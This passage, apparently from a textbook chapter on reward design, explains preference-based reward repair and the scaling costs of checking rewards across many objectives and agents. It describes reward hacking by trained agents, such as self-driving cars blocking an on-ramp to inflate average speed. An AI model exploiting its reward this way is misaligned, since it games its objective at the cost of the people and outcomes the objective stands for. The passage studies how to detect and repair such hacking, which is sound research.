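Preference-based reward repair, or PBRR, corrects a reward after an agent has started to exploit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and add a learned correction:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Ask people to compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers.
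3. Adjust the correction so that the repaired reward agrees with their preferences.
4. Train again and repeat.

The comparisons therefore include the behaviour that training finds, which a sample collected beforehand may miss. A preference can be satisfied by raising the reward of the better trajectory or lowering that of the worse one. PBRR favours lowering because it assumes that most reward hacking comes from rewarding bad behaviour too much. It also tries not to change the reward where the reward already ranks a pair correctly. For example, if self-driving cars achieve a high average speed by blocking an on-ramp, the method learns a penalty for blocking the ramp and mostly leaves the rest of the reward unchanged.

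Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on traffic, pandemic response, glucose control and tomato watering. In all four, it outperformed the reference policy and, within the number of preferences they allowed, matched or outperformed every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from scratch. PBRR still did at least as well as the alternatives when the reference policy was random, whereas the penalty on visit counts described earlier needs a reasonably good base policy.

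The preferences came from the true reward with some simulated noise, not from people. Each comparison covered whole trajectories, which have 5,760 steps in glucose control, so a person might find it hard to say which of two is better. The results are averages over three training runs.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people's preferences contain no errors and are based on how far each trajectory falls short of the best possible behaviour. The repaired reward is then unhackable, but only over two policies, the trained one and the reference. It may still rank other policies wrongly. In glucose control, training for longer than during the repair eventually lowered the true reward. A designer who later uses a stronger algorithm would need to collect more feedback.

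### The cost of more objectives and more agents

A set of m trajectories contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so 12 trajectories give 66 pairs and 1,200 give 719,400. People do not have to judge every pair if their answers are consistent, and about 30 well-chosen comparisons are then enough to sort 12 trajectories. The designer may need many more trajectories to cover the possible trade-offs, which is the greater difficulty.

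If each objective can turn out well or badly, three objectives have eight possible combinations of outcomes and ten have 1,024. Checking every combination becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows. The same problem arises with the joint actions of a large group of agents.

Checking and correcting a reward function takes much less work if the utility is a weighted sum of objectives that are already measured correctly. With ten objectives, the designer only has to estimate nine ratios between weights. If a person can compare any two outcomes, each comparison can halve the possible range of one ratio. Seven comparisons then narrow that range to less than 1% of its original width, so 63 are enough for all nine ratios. This method fails if the utility depends on whichever objective scores worst, or if an important objective is missing.

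The corrections also differ in how quickly the resources they need grow with the number of objectives and agents. The table gives our estimates, because the studies of these methods did not vary either number.

| Correction | With more objectives | With more agents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate records | One more score for each objective | One more set of scores for each agent |
| Tiered rewards | States become harder to put in one order | The number of joint states to sort can grow exponentially |
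| Inverse reward design | More uncertain weights, so more reasons for caution | Planning for the group can become exponentially harder |
| Reward repair | More possible errors for people to find | Each private reward may need its own correction |

For reward repair, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a theoretical upper bound on the total shortfall over T rounds. They assume the true return is a weighted sum of d known features, and the bound grows roughly as d√T. Keeping the average shortfall per round the same with ten times as many features could therefore take 100 times as many rounds. The actual number may be much lower, since this is only an upper bound, and it applies to a version of the method that they did not test.

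With several agents, the designer also has to check each private reward against the global one. An average over all situations can be misleading. In the house with two robots, factoredness was 67% overall but only 33% when the other robot was in the kitchen. Since the private reward is highest in the kitchen, training sends the other robot there more often. If it spends 90% of its time in the kitchen and 5% in each of the other rooms, average factoredness falls to 38%, although neither reward has changed.

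Measuring agreement state by state would show the designer where the private reward fails, but the number of states to check grows with the number of agents. If the designer can calculate a difference reward, this check is unnecessary, because a difference reward is factored in every state. For rewards with several objectives, Muslimani and colleagues suggest, as future work, adapting their coefficient to show which parts of a reward conflict with people's preferences.
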